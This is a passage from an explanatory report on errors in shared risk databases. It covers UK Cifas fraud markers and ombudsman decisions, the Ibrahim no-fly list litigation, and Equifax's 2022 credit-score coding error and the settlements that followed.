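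The victim could have complained about Santander, but Santander had only relied on what TSB recorded, and the ombudsman's decision about Mr O suggests that the complaint would probably have failed. That leaves Cifas' own review, the data regulator and the courts. Tim Thomas, a lawyer whose firm represents 40 to 60 clients a year in disputes over closed accounts and markers, told Lipson that suing over inaccurate data is "extremely expensive". One of his clients needed two years to get an entry removed.

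### What a user must do when it finds a marker

In *Information for Consumers*, a leaflet about the database, Cifas reassures the public that members who find a record "must not simply reject an application or close a facility" and have to investigate further.

Cifas (2018) published a post on its website by Nick White, head fraud analyst at TruNarrative, a partner firm that connects businesses to the database. White welcomed changes to the database's Handbook that gave members "the flexibility to automatically decline" applicants. This would free staff from reviewing people whom a firm had already judged high risk.

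The Financial Ombudsman Service set a third standard in Mr O's case, *DRN-4938196*. It held that it was reasonable for TSB to rely on the database, and that TSB "didn't have to conduct its own investigation" into why another firm had filed the marker or whether the marker was correct.

The three can be reconciled because the investigation that the leaflet describes is narrower than a reader might expect. Its purpose is to confirm that the personal data on the application is correct. A bank can do this by establishing that the applicant is the person in the entry, and can then refuse the applicant without checking whether the entry is true. Software may be able to do the same. Cifas' current notice to applicants still allows for automated decisions, provided the member has told people that it makes them.

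Cifas could have written a stricter rule for markers, as it did for the intelligence reports it sends to some members. These reports warn of possible fraud before anyone has proved it, and members must not use one as their reason for refusing or dropping a customer. The difference makes sense if a marker has already passed a test of evidence and a report has not, but it means that members rely on how well the filer applied the test.

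Firms may treat people with markers less harshly than the rules permit. The FCA found that the 13 payment firms it reviewed were not automatically declining new applicants with markers, and were referring them for an individual risk assessment. This suggests that a marker does not always lead to instant refusal. But these firms are a small part of a membership that includes lenders, insurers and phone companies, and they may assess an applicant's risk without investigating the marker itself.

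### How the error passes from firm to firm

Mr O's case shows the process in the most detail. In February 2023 two firms, which the ombudsman calls I and S, filed markers against him and his company. Firm I alleged a false application, and firm S alleged misuse of a facility. That July he applied for a savings account at TSB, where he already had a current account. TSB found the markers, refused the application and gave notice that it would close his current account too.

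Mr O had learned of the markers when other banks closed his accounts. He told Cifas that he was a victim of identity theft. A protective entry replaced Firm I's marker, but Firm S's marker stayed, and TSB relied on it. He said another bank listened to him and offered to reopen his account. So the database listed him as a victim and a suspect at the same time, and two banks that heard his explanation responded in opposite ways.

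Firm S may have been right. It had alleged a different kind of fraud from firm I and may have had better evidence. TSB did not have to find out whether the allegation was true, and the ombudsman did not decide because the complaint was only about TSB. In the meantime, Mr O could not receive his wages in the account. He borrowed cash and ran up debt on a credit card. TSB let him keep his TSB credit card and kept sending him loan advertisements.

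The ombudsman reasoned that TSB could act on the record alone because firms must record "matters of fact" on the database. Yet the filing standard is reasonable grounds to believe that a fraud took place, and in the Audi case the ombudsman stressed that a filer need not prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. A user of the database therefore treats the filer's reasonable belief as fact, although nobody has learned more about what happened.

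Suppose the filer's belief was wrong. Under Cifas' Principles, each member is responsible for the accuracy of the cases it files and for using other members' data proportionately. A user that confirms the applicant's identity, considers its own appetite for risk and closes the account has followed the rules. Cifas shares responsibility for the quality of the data equally with its members, but it reviews a disputed case only after the filer has given its final response. The ombudsman can correctly find under these rules that the user acted fairly. Ten banks could each close an account this way without doing anything wrong. Only the filer made a mistake, and the person may not be its customer.

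There are good reasons to let users rely on a marker. The user doesn't have the filer's evidence, and if every bank had to repeat the investigation, an honest customer would face the same questions at each one. A fraudster could use the delay to open more accounts. The easiest extra check is to call the filer, as a finance company called FAS did in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3674542*. The filer confirmed its record, FAS refused the application, and the ombudsman said that FAS "went even further" than it had to. Such a call would catch a typing error or a marker that the filer had forgotten to delete, but not a bad judgment, for the same reason that asking the filer whether its entry is right reveals little in American databases.

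A better check would be to ask the applicant about the marker, then ask the filer about the applicant's answer. Mr O's other bank seems to have asked him. The rules permit this check but give banks no reason to do it, since a bank may lose money by ignoring a true marker but loses only a customer it knows little about by obeying a false one.

Markers can also take a long time to have an effect. Only one of the firms in the FCA's review checked its existing customers against the database in real time, and one new marker went unnoticed for more than two years. The FCA sees this as a weakness, and slow checks do make it harder to catch money mules. But they also mean that a bank may close the account of someone with a false marker years after the event, when emails and phone records that could have helped them are gone. With faster checks, the person would learn of the marker sooner, but several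 banks could close their accounts at once.

### Markers in predictive models

The 2018 changes also let members use the data in scorecards and predictive models. White suggested going further and using the database for machine learning. A firm could learn from past cases what a high-risk application looks like and compare new applicants with that profile. White described this as an opportunity, not something members were already doing, and urged caution. White thought firms should use "white box" models, whose reasoning people can follow, because a model that nobody understands might conflict with the Principles. White also asked how a firm could show that a person would have reached the same decision as the automated process.

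When a marker is used to train a model, it can also harm people it doesn't name, by raising the scores of strangers who resemble the person it does. One false marker among hundreds of thousands will hardly affect the model, but a repeated mistake might. Thomas told Lipson that banks often misjudge Nigerian clients "of impeccable standing", whose business funds may arrive through informal networks of acquaintances because sterling is hard to obtain. Thomas called this a degree of racial profiling. If Thomas is right, a model could learn to distrust the same payments from people whom no bank has ever marked.

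The missing markers would also distort a model trained on the database. Firms reported only 37% of the money mules they dropped as customers, so a model that treated everyone without a marker as honest would mislabel the other 63%. It would also learn more from banks that file markers often than from banks that rarely do.

Correction also becomes harder. If the filer deletes a false marker, later searches no longer find it, but a model that a member has already trained on it doesn't change until the member retrains it. The people affected can't discover the marker's remaining influence on the model by asking Cifas for their file.

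### What a complaint can achieve

A person can be approved for credit soon after a marker is deleted. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 2575441*, Halifax had placed a marker against Mr D because it could not verify the income on his application. He complained to both Cifas and the ombudsman, and the marker was deleted around September 2020. Another lender approved him for a mortgage shortly afterwards. The ombudsman's investigator recommended that Halifax pay him £300.

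In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5311411*, Miss A opened two accounts with Virgin Money in June 2024 and said she soon lost her debit card. Her savings account received 19 suspicious payments totalling £1,148.51, and someone had set up a new device to access it. Virgin Money suspected that she was a money mule, closed her accounts and filed a marker against her in the National Fraud Database without first asking her whether she was entitled to the money.

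The ombudsman, Sandra Quinn, found that the evidence amounted only to suspicion. Virgin Money had not supplied evidence of the original scam, and the statements it sent left out a £1.45 transfer it was relying on. In 2025, Quinn told the bank to remove the marker but awarded no compensation. Quinn could see why the bank had been suspicious, and thought the marker had been on file for a relatively short time.

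By then Miss A had also lost her main account, which was with another bank. Virgin Money had told that bank about a fraudulent payment, and it had closed the account. Deleting the marker could not undo this, because Virgin Money had warned the other bank directly. Miss A said that she had lost the chance to complain about the other bank because of the long wait. Quinn disagreed. Even if she had lost that chance, the decision in Mr O's case suggests that her complaint would probably have failed, since the other bank had good reason to believe the warning when it came.

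People do not automatically receive compensation when the filer is found to have lacked evidence. In *DRN 5950965*, Quinn (2025) also ordered TSB to remove a marker from the record of Miss M, whose cousin had misused her account, but refused compensation because Miss M's own actions had made the misuse possible.

In *DRN-5680178*, the Financial Ombudsman Service rejected all of Mr W's complaint about a marker that Virgin Money had filed in 2021. He discovered the marker after his main bank account was closed without warning in March 2025. He said that he had never opened an account with Virgin Money and that hackers had attacked another of his accounts at about the same time. He also had letters from that period in which he told his other bank that he knew nothing about the money. But other banks had notified Virgin Money four times that scammed customers had sent money to the account, and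 Virgin Money had posted the card and PIN to Mr W's home.

As with Miss A, Virgin Money had failed to question Mr W in 2021. Quinn thought questioning him would have made no difference, because he would have denied everything, as he did to his other bank. Quinn may be right, and the evidence against Mr W was stronger than that against Miss A. But an impostor who had stolen his details would probably have given his real address too, and the stolen money left by instant transfer, which may not have required the card. If he was innocent, a false marker could remain against him until 2027 with the ombudsman's approval.

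This is possible because the ombudsman judges the filer's grounds for the marker, not the person's guilt. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* says the service will ask whether a firm can show that the customer met the test for a marker. In the Audi case, the ombudsman said the service cannot compel witnesses or take sworn evidence as a court can. The business owner said emails and security-camera footage would have helped if the lender had raised its concerns at the time, but the ombudsman replied that the lender had no duty to raise them then. An innocent person can therefore lose because the impersonation was convincing, or because evidence disappeared before anyone told them about the marker.

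A marker can remain in the database even after its filer says it has been deleted. In a case against the credit bureau Experian, the Financial Ombudsman Service found that the company had told a Mr T that his markers were gone when they were not. Two of his bank accounts were closed in April and May 2019, and lenders declined about 16 of his applications. The ombudsman thought the markers were the most likely cause. Mr T learned of them only because he asked one of the banks for his data after it closed his account. Repeated refusals can also lower a person's credit score, as Lipson notes, so the harm can persist in credit records after a marker is deleted.

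### Complaints, markers and the missing error rate

The most recent complaint figures specific to Cifas are from 2023. The ombudsman told Lipson that it had received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas and upheld 31% of such complaints. The number of complaints had fallen over five years, while the uphold rate had changed little. Across all types of complaint, the ombudsman upheld 34% in 2024/25 and 30% in 2025/26 (Financial Ombudsman Service, *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*). Consumers who complain about markers therefore seem to win about as often as anyone else. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data regulator, also receives complaints about markers, but it refused a request for statistics on them (ICO, *IC-390844-H7K1*, 2025).

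The 31% figure covers only disputes that reached the ombudsman, so it does not show what share of all markers are false. People who accept that a marker is fair have little reason to complain, and the ombudsman sees only disputes that the filer has already had a chance to settle. Cifas says that most disputes end with the filer. Some of those end because the filer deletes the marker, and the ombudsman's figures do not include these deletions.

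In its reply to Which?, Cifas said that the number of cases the ombudsman overturned was "extremely low" beside the 409,000 that members recorded in 2022. If the ombudsman upheld 31% of 1,155 complaints, that is about 358 complaints, or 0.09% of the 409,000 cases. But many of those cases were records of victims, who had no accusation to overturn. Members filed about 70,000 misuse markers in the same year, and 358 is 0.5% of those. This isn't the error rate either, because some of the complaints concerned other types of marker or markers from earlier years.

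Nobody knows what share of people with false markers ever reach the ombudsman. Suppose 2% of those 70,000 misuse markers were false. That would be 1,400 people, and about one in four would have to complain and win to produce 358 successes. If 10% were false, that would be 7,000 people, and only about one in twenty would have to do so. The complaint figures fit both possibilities equally well. The one-in-twenty rate is plausible because filers don't have to tell people about markers, and people like Mr W can lose even if they are innocent.

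Cifas's stronger argument is that the database prevents fraud. It put members' savings at £1.6 billion in 2022 and at £2.4 billion in 2025. In an assessment of its legal basis, Cifas argues that customers would pay more for loans and insurance without these savings, and that victims of identity theft also have a strong interest in the database. The savings are an estimate, because nobody can observe a fraud that did not happen, and a firm that refuses an honest applicant because of a false marker is likely to see the refusal as a prevented fraud. But even if the estimate were several times too high, the benefit would still be large. Thomas told Lipson that Cifas faces no scrutiny at all. In its reply to Which?, Cifas pointed to its complaints procedure and published policies. The ICO also audited Cifas in 2014, according to its legal assessment.

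The FCA's favorable findings about filings are more useful here than the complaint figures because the regulator examined the files. But it assessed whether firms had met the standard of proof, and Mr W's marker met that standard. Measuring the error rate would require sampling people with markers and finding out what they had actually done.

Banks also used Cifas to check a different list, of people whom the Home office, the interior ministry, recorded as being in the country unlawfully. From 2014, British law barred banks from opening current accounts for anyone on it. The Register's *Blighty's Home Office database blunders will deprive hundreds of GB driving licences* (2016) reports that the immigration inspector David Bolt examined 169 cases in which banks had refused an account. In 10% of them, the person should not have been on the list, even though the Home Office updated it every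 week. Immigration status is easier to verify than fraud, so the figure can't be applied to fraud markers. Bolt could not say how many people the errors had affected, because banks did not have to tell the Home Office or Cifas when they refused someone an account.

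## The no-fly list and one wrongly completed form

Governments also keep shared risk databases, and a wrong entry in one can lead to an arrest. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, because she was on the US no-fly list. The airline had the right person, but an FBI agent had put her on the list by accident. The sanctions-list match that kept Sergio Ramirez from buying a car, by contrast, was a confusion of names.

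Ibrahim sued, and in December 2013 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, held the first trial of a no-fly listing. Most of what the public knows about the error comes from the court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014).

### Six boxes

In November 2004, FBI agent Kevin Kelley filled in a form to nominate Ibrahim for terrorist watchlists. The form listed six databases, with instructions to check those in which she should *not* appear. Kelley instead checked the four in which he wanted her to appear and left the other two blank, so he nominated her only for the two he had meant to exclude.

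| Database | Purpose | Kelley's intention | Result of the form | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly list | Refusing boarding | Off | On | Removed January 2005 |
| IBIS | Border inspection | Off | On | No removal on record |
| Selectee list | Extra airport screening | On | Off | On it by January 2005, removed that December |
| CLASS | Visa and passport decisions | On | Off | In it by January 2005, and again from October 2009 |
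| TUSCAN | Sharing with Canada | On | Off | Added around December 2005 |
| TACTICS | Sharing with Australia | On | Off | Added around December 2005 |

The form made such a mistake easy, because leaving a box blank meant the person would be listed. *Ibrahim v. U.S. Dep't of Homeland Sec* (Wardlaw, 2019) reproduces the form's instructions, under which a person whose agent checked no boxes would go into every appropriate database.

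Kelley's nomination went to the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI runs with staff from several agencies. The center manages the government's central watchlist and exports each entry to the lists that other agencies use. Most of the evidence against a person is in a separate, classified database. In 2004 the agencies had no common standard for nominations. They later adopted "reasonable suspicion", which requires specific facts linking a person to terrorism.

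Alsup found that race, religion and ethnicity did not motivate the mistake on the form. He made no finding about why the FBI was interested in Ibrahim. Kelley interviewed her in December 2004 and asked about her thesis, her husband, her involvement in the Muslim community and her upcoming trip to a conference in Hawaii.

### At the airport

Ibrahim arrived for that trip on January 2, 2005, needing a wheelchair because she was recovering from surgery. The airline had to refuse her boarding, and its staff called the police, who held her for about two hours. Paramedics came to give her medication. According to ProPublica, she then learned that she had been on the no-fly list when a Homeland Security official apologized and told her she was off it. She flew to Hawaii the next day with a boarding pass marked for extra screening.

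The center had worked out within about a day that she did not belong on the no-fly list, but it left her in the central watchlist, on the selectee list and in CLASS, the State Department's visa database. The form as Kelley completed it should have kept her out of the last two, and Alsup did not explain in his findings how she came to be in them.

### How the visa was lost

On January 3, an official in the State Department's visa office emailed a colleague about a stack of visas, including Ibrahim's, that were awaiting revocation because of entries in the FBI file covered by Kelley's form. The official wrote that the cases contained "virtually no derogatory information". To learn why the FBI was investigating each person, the office had to ask the agent, and agents did not call back promptly, if at all. The office therefore decided that if the FBI had opened an investigation, it would treat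 that as a sign that the person might be ineligible.

The State Department revoked Ibrahim's visa on January 31. An official who handled revocations guessed she would probably qualify for a new one, but said the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later". Ibrahim found out in March, when she tried to fly back to see a thesis adviser who was very ill. She had spent about a month's salary on the ticket.

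If Kelley had filled in the form correctly, Ibrahim would probably have avoided the arrest but might still have lost her visa. The visa office revoked it because the FBI had an investigation open, and Kelley had meant to put her in the visa database anyway. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case states that the error on the form spread through other databases and caused the revocation, but Alsup's findings do not go that far. The State Department's own mistake was to treat an investigation as evidence without asking what it was based on, much as Santander turned an old suspicion about Mr G into a new marker.

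### Off the list, then on again

In February 2006, two weeks after Ibrahim sued, a government agent asked that she be removed from every watchlist, because the case was closed and she had "no nexus to terrorism". The center took seven months to remove her from the central watchlist. It put her back in March 2007 and removed her again that May, and the government gave no reason at trial for either change.

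In 2009 she applied for a visa to attend proceedings in her lawsuit. In October, three weeks after her interview, an agency nominated her to the central watchlist again, under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard. This entry went only to the State Department's visa database and a Homeland Security database called TECS. In December a consular officer refused the visa under a law with nine grounds for exclusion, and wrote "(Terrorist)" beside the section number. The government refused her another visa in 2013, and her lawyers learned of it from government counsel during the trial.

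By then the government had conceded that Ibrahim was not, and never had been, a threat to national security. Alsup read the classified information behind the 2009 and 2013 refusals. He wrote that it was different from Kelley's mistake and, if accurate, justified the refusals. Some of the nine grounds do not require the applicant to be dangerous; one covers the spouses and children of certain excluded people. So these refusals were probably not caused by the wrongly completed form. But Ibrahim had no way to know that, and she could not challenge information she was not allowed to see.

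Her daughter, a US citizen, ran into a related problem on her way to testify. The central watchlist included an entry indicating that other agencies might have information relevant to whether the daughter could enter the country. Such an entry makes no sense for a citizen, because the immigration rules on admission don't apply to citizens. Border officials saw within six minutes that she appeared to be a citizen, but still asked the airline to call them when she checked in. The subject line of their email began "POSSIBLE NO BOARD REQUEST". She was unable to board in Kuala Lumpur and missed the trial. Officials corrected her record the next day.

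### What survives a deletion

Deleting an entry from the central watchlist does not automatically delete the copies the center has already exported. The State Department maintains its visa database separately, so a bad entry that arrived there in 2004 could remain after the center had corrected the watchlist. Alsup could not tell from the trial record whether the agencies had removed every copy of Ibrahim's entry.

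Deleting the copies would still have left a new entry that the State Department created after revoking the visa. The department added it to warn any consular officer who handled a future application that Ibrahim might be inadmissible. Because the entry recorded the department's own decision, a search for Kelley's designations could miss it. The visa office also keeps files explaining such entries until the person is 90 and has not applied for a visa in ten years.

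Correcting a record does not reverse a decision either. Ibrahim did not get her visa back when she came off the no-fly list, or when the center found that she did not meet the standard for the watchlist at all. She had to apply again, which led to a new search of government files.

Alsup compared the problem to "a bad credit report that will never go away". In January 2014 he ordered the government to search all its terrorist watchlists and records, including ten that he named, for entries identifying Ibrahim. The government had to remove every reference to Kelley's mistaken designations, or add a correction in the same paragraph warning readers not to rely on them. Officials had to swear by April 15 that they had done this and describe the steps they took for each list. Alsup also barred the agencies from relying on what Kelley had meant to put on the form, so if they wanted Ibrahim on a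 list, they had to properly nominate her again.

The government also had to tell Ibrahim that she had been off the no-fly list since 2005, which legal grounds it had used to refuse her visas, and that she could apply for a waiver. Alsup did not order the government to give her a visa or delete the 2009 entry. His order thoroughly addressed the original mistake and its copies but left the later decisions in place.

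Many other records also appear to have been wrong. Alsup cited a 2007 Justice Department audit of 105 watchlist records, which found that 38% had errors or inconsistencies that the center's own quality checks had missed. The audit also found problems with 45% of the records involved in travelers' complaints, though people who complain are more likely to have a faulty record. In a review completed in January 2007, the government had decided to cut the no-fly list from 71,872 records to 34,230.

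### What secrecy added

The government does not tell people when it puts them on a watchlist. Ibrahim filed a complaint with the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in March 2005 and waited almost a year for a reply. The letter said that the government had made any warranted corrections to her records, but not whether there had been any. Alsup held that this fell short of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures.

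The complaint process was also weak because the center's staff only reviewed existing records and did not have to contact the agency that had made the nomination. Asking the filer to confirm an entry often achieves little in the fraud databases, but here one question could have exposed the mistake, because Kelley knew which lists he had intended. He learned of it only in September 2013, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath.

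Four months earlier, the government had told Ibrahim her watchlist history for the first time, and that the no-fly listing was inadvertent. Until then it had resisted her requests, partly by arguing that her past status was irrelevant to the case. The Intercept (2014) reported that Attorney General Eric Holder had formally declared that disclosing what she asked for would likely cause serious damage to national security. At trial, Alsup had to ask the press and public to leave at least ten times. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first released its findings in February 2014, but the government had redacted the 2006 request to take Ibrahim off every list and the reason for it. The full text came out that April.

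*Lawyers who challenged "no-fly" order finally get paid* (2020), a post on Papers, Please!, a site that campaigns for freedom of travel, calls Holder's declaration "apparently perjured". The accusation is unfair on the available evidence, because Alsup upheld the state-secrets claim for nearly all the classified documents. But he rejected most of the government's other claims for withholding unclassified documents from Ibrahim, and found that disclosing Kelley's mistake revealed no useful sources or methods.

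The government has good reasons for secrecy. Suspects who learn that they are on a list can change their behavior, avoid detection and destroy evidence, and may work out how investigators found them. Reassuring only innocent people would also fail, because anyone who got no reassurance could infer that they were listed. Alsup accepted much of this, writing that warning people before listing them would help terrorists, and that agencies may keep their lists secret until they act against a person in some concrete way that a court can review.

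This reasoning is much weaker for someone the government has already publicly arrested and then cleared. Ibrahim knew she had been on the no-fly list because an official had told her. Hiding the cause protected no investigation of her and left her unable to tell whether her visa problems came from the same mistake.

### Fifteen years in court

Ibrahim sued in January 2006. Alsup twice dismissed her claims against the federal government, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit revived the case in 2008 and again in 2012. In 2012, the court ruled that a foreigner who had left the United States could still bring constitutional claims if she had strong ties to the country. She won at trial almost eight years after filing, and the government did not appeal.

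The argument over legal fees lasted nearly seven more years. Her lawyers had worked without pay and asked for $3.6 million in fees at market rates. Alsup awarded them about $420,000. In January 2019 the Ninth Circuit set the award aside, holding that a judge must assess the government's position as a whole, not stage by stage, and that claims a court never needed to decide do not count as defeats. A finding that the government had acted in bad faith would have removed a $125-an-hour cap on fees. The Ninth Circuit did not make that finding, but told Alsup to reconsider the question in light of all the government's conduct.

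Judge Wardlaw was scathing about that conduct, noting in the opinion that the government had used 26 lawyers and at least 13,400 hours to defend a listing it knew was wrong. The opinion dates that knowledge to November 2004, which is hard to reconcile with Kelley not learning of his mistake until 2013. But the center certainly knew by January 2005 that Ibrahim should not be on the no-fly list. The Supreme Court refused to hear the government's appeal, and in December 2020 the government settled for an undisclosed amount. Ibrahim, by then a professor in Malaysia, still could not enter the United States.

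### Redress for travelers today

Travelers now complain through DHS TRIP, a Homeland Security program. Since 2015, US citizens, nationals and permanent residents whom an airline has refused to board can ask whether they are on the no-fly list and, where security permits, why. They can send evidence and appeal to the head of the TSA. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the government cannot end a lawsuit over a listing just by taking the person off the list.

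GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 289 watchlist-related complaints from Americans and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023. Of these, 88 led to removal from the watchlist, and another 21 came from people officials had mistaken for someone on it. Some of the 88 entries may have been justified when agencies made them. Only nine people asked for the reasons behind a no-fly listing, and eight of those cases were still open at the end of the period. In August 2025 the agencies still had no overall deadlines for handling complaints.

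A foreign student in Ibrahim's position could file a complaint but would have no right to learn the reasons. GAO also describes watchlist entries for people who do not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard but have some connection to a suspect. The center sends these entries to the State Department and Homeland Security, which also received Ibrahim's 2009 entry. The government has never said whether hers was one of them.

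## Equifax's miscalculated credit scores in 2022

For about three weeks in the spring of 2022, Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, sold lenders wrong credit scores. The entries in people's files were correct, but one of the company's servers miscalculated scores from them, so every lender that bought scores from that server could have received wrong ones. On August 17, 2026, a federal court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement for about four million people, according to *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick.

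### From a file to a score

When someone applies for a loan, the lender asks a credit bureau for a score, either directly or through a reseller. The bureau's software takes the person's file, which lists accounts, payments and recent applications for credit, and calculates summary facts called attributes, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of inquiries in the past month. A scoring model, often one made by FICO, then combines the attributes into a score. The bureau also sells attributes to other companies, which use them in their own scoring models.

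Equifax ran some of these calculations on its Online Model Server, an old system it planned to replace. On March 17, 2022, it changed the server's code. Many attributes depend on the current date, but after the change some models used a fixed date instead, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025). The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system.

Suppose the server was stuck on January 1 and a lender asked for a score on April 1. Every account would look three months too young, which tends to lower a score. A credit application from mid-December would still count as an inquiry from the past month, which also lowers it. But the software might ignore an application from mid-March because it would appear to be in the future, and this would raise the score. The same fault could therefore raise one applicant's score, lower another's and leave a third's unchanged. Lenders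 with different scoring models could also share the error if their models used the same wrong attributes.

Equifax began investigating on March 22, partly fixed the problem on April 6 and fully fixed it on April 8, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the state. Wrong scores therefore kept going out for two weeks after the investigation began.

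### Why the counts differ

In August 2022, Equifax (2022) announced that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had changed by 25 points or more. The class in the lawsuit is more than 13 times as large because it includes people whose scores changed by much less.

| Who is counted | Number of people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a wrong score or attribute that Equifax sent to a third party | About 4 million | Orrick |
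| People whose scores were at least 10 points too low | Over 600,000 | CFPB |
| People seeking credit whose scores moved 25 points or more, up or down | Under 300,000 | Equifax |
| People whose scores were at least 25 points too low | 139,000 | CFPB |

The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) includes people in the class if their score was off by even one point, or if an attribute was wrong but the score didn't change. Equifax's figure also covers only people who were seeking credit. Its count for Pennsylvania left out "soft" inquiries, which do not appear on a credit report or affect a score. But soft inquiries probably explain little of the gap, since including them in New York raised the number of people with lowered scores only from about 76,000 to just over 77,000, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.

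Equifax counted about 51,000 people in Pennsylvania whose scores were lowered by any amount. Scaling up either state's figure by its share of the US population gives a rough estimate of 1.3 million people nationwide. If that is right, about two-thirds of the class had scores that were too high, or wrong attributes that did not lower their scores. If the two 25-point counts in the table cover the same population, up to about 160,000 people had scores at least 25 points too high, and some may have received better terms than they otherwise would have.

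Most changes were small. At one bank, an estimated 18% of applicants had wrong scores, which were off by an average of 8 points, according to The Real Deal (2022), a property news site citing a Wall Street Journal report. Such a change matters mainly to people near a lender's cutoff. If a lender refuses anyone below 660, losing 8 points shuts out an applicant who should have scored 665 but not one who should have scored 700. Equifax told borrowers on its advice page that only a small number of people might have received a different decision. The CFPB concluded that thousands might have been offered worse terms. Both can be true, since several thousand people would be a tiny fraction of four million.

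A wrong score was also easier to get around than a fraud marker, because the applicant could try a lender that used another bureau or apply again after April 8. However, few people would have known that waiting might help.

### Why a dispute could not have revealed the fault

If a lender refused someone in late March because of a wrong score, the lender's notice would name Equifax and the person could order their file, but every account in it would be correct. If the person disputed an entry anyway, the filer would confirm it. Unlike in the bank-account disputes, the filer's records would be correct, so checking them would not reveal the server's fault.

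Few people could have noticed the problem by watching their scores. National Mortgage News reports that only dozens of the affected New Yorkers had paid Equifax for a product that showed them their score during those weeks. Those customers would also have needed to know their correct score to notice the error.

Lenders had the same difficulty. At the bank where 18% of applicants had wrong scores, the average score across all applicants would have fallen by only 1.4 points (0.18 × 8) even if every error had been downward. Some errors were upward, so the actual change was probably smaller, and an ordinary change in who applied that month could easily hide it. A lender that also bought scores from Experian or TransUnion might have noticed a discrepancy for one applicant, but the bureaus hold different information, so their scores often differ anyway. Only Equifax could compare the scores it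 had sent to all its customers and recalculate them.

Another Equifax coding error, from March 2022, shows how correcting a record differs from correcting a calculation. The error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files, according to the CFPB. Anyone who ordered an affected file could see the same debt listed twice and dispute it. Equifax fixed the error on April 12 but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup, it found 10,000 more, some possibly dating from as early as January 2020.

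Once Equifax repaired the server, every new score was free of the error, and there were no files to correct. But lenders had already used the miscalculated scores to refuse applicants and set interest rates, and the repair did not change those decisions.

### How lenders and borrowers found out

Equifax first notified lenders around May 20, six weeks after the fix, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*. Fannie Mae (2022), a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, said on June 1 that the error might have affected about 12% of scores based on Equifax data in the period. That month, Equifax's chief executive, Mark Begor, told investors that the impact would be "quite small, not something that is meaningful to Equifax". Equifax later said he had been referring to the impact on its finances.

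The public found out on August 2, nearly four months after the fix, when the Wall Street Journal reported the error and Equifax confirmed it. Senator Warren's office criticized the company in a letter for not alerting consumers. Equifax advised people who thought they might have been affected to contact their lender. But borrowers had no way to tell whether their scores had been wrong, and lenders could tell only by using the updated scores Equifax was providing.

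Fannie Mae at first reminded mortgage lenders of their duty to correct wrong credit data. On June 24, it and its counterpart Freddie Mac issued new guidance. Fannie Mae had decided that the errors in the underlying credit data were not material, according to Orrick's *Fannie and Freddie release updated guidance on credit score coding glitch* (2022). Lenders did not have to update the credit report or reassess a mortgage solely because of the coding error, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not make them buy a loan back for that reason alone, according to a summary by Tenaco. This protected borrowers whose scores had been too high, because a reassessment could have put their loans at risk. It also left lenders with little reason to look for borrowers who were paying too much.

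Equifax offered to reimburse lenders that lowered a customer's interest rate, and insurers that lowered a premium, to match the correct score. National Mortgage News reports that dozens of lenders and insurers accepted. In Pennsylvania, Equifax had to honor all requests it received by the end of 2024. The offer suited people who had received a loan on worse terms, since the lender could calculate the difference, but it did much less for people who were refused a loan, because they had no loan to adjust.

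### The penalties

Pennsylvania settled with Equifax in March 2024 for $485,000, and New York settled in January 2025 for $725,000. Each sum is about $9.50 per resident whose score Equifax said had fallen. Pennsylvania's money went to the state. That settlement also required Equifax, for four years, to review any code that might affect credit scores before using it in a live system and to train developers to keep live and test systems separate.

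The CFPB issued an order against Equifax on January 17, 2025, imposing a $15 million penalty. The agency found that Equifax had lacked reasonable procedures for accuracy and had acted unfairly by selling the wrong scores. Most of the order concerns other failings, particularly that Equifax accepted filers' answers to disputes without checking them, so only part of the penalty can be for the scores. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

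### The class action

Borrowers first sued in August 2022. Equifax asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that credit scores do not fall under the relevant provisions of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Law360 reported. If Equifax had won this point, the duty of accuracy might have covered the entries behind a score but not the score itself. In September 2023, Judge Leigh Martin May let the claim under the Act proceed as a possible class action (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2023, *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*). The judge dismissed a negligence claim and a request for a court order against Equifax, which left the borrowers to pursue damages.

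The two sides filed their settlement on August 12, 2026. The borrowers' lawyers call it by far the largest class settlement under the Act, as reported in AJC's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). Equifax still denies breaking the law. The settlement still needs final approval, and Kiplinger gives the hearing date as January 22, 2027.

Everyone who submits a valid claim will receive an equal share of what remains after costs. The lawyers may ask for up to a third of the fund, plus up to $500,000 in expenses. They estimate payments of $95 to $280. If about $65 million is left, that range implies that only 6% to 17% of the class will claim. If all four million people claimed, each would get about $16. People who neither claim nor opt out will receive nothing and lose the right to sue over the error. Equifax will not get back any of the unclaimed money.

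Equal shares are simple to pay, but they don't reflect how much each person lost. Someone who missed out on a mortgage gets the same amount as someone whose score was a point too low. The class also includes people whose scores were too high, although the proposed claim form requires claimants to sign under the words "I believe that I was harmed and wish to recover." Anyone with a large loss could opt out and sue alone, but would probably have to show what the lender would have done with the correct score.

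### Why Equifax could identify the people affected

The settlement requires Equifax to supply a list of class members from its records, and the administrator then writes to each of them, so people do not have to discover the errors themselves. The agreement set a deadline of September 28, 2026 for the emails. For many people, the email would have been the first personal notice of an error that was by then more than four years old.

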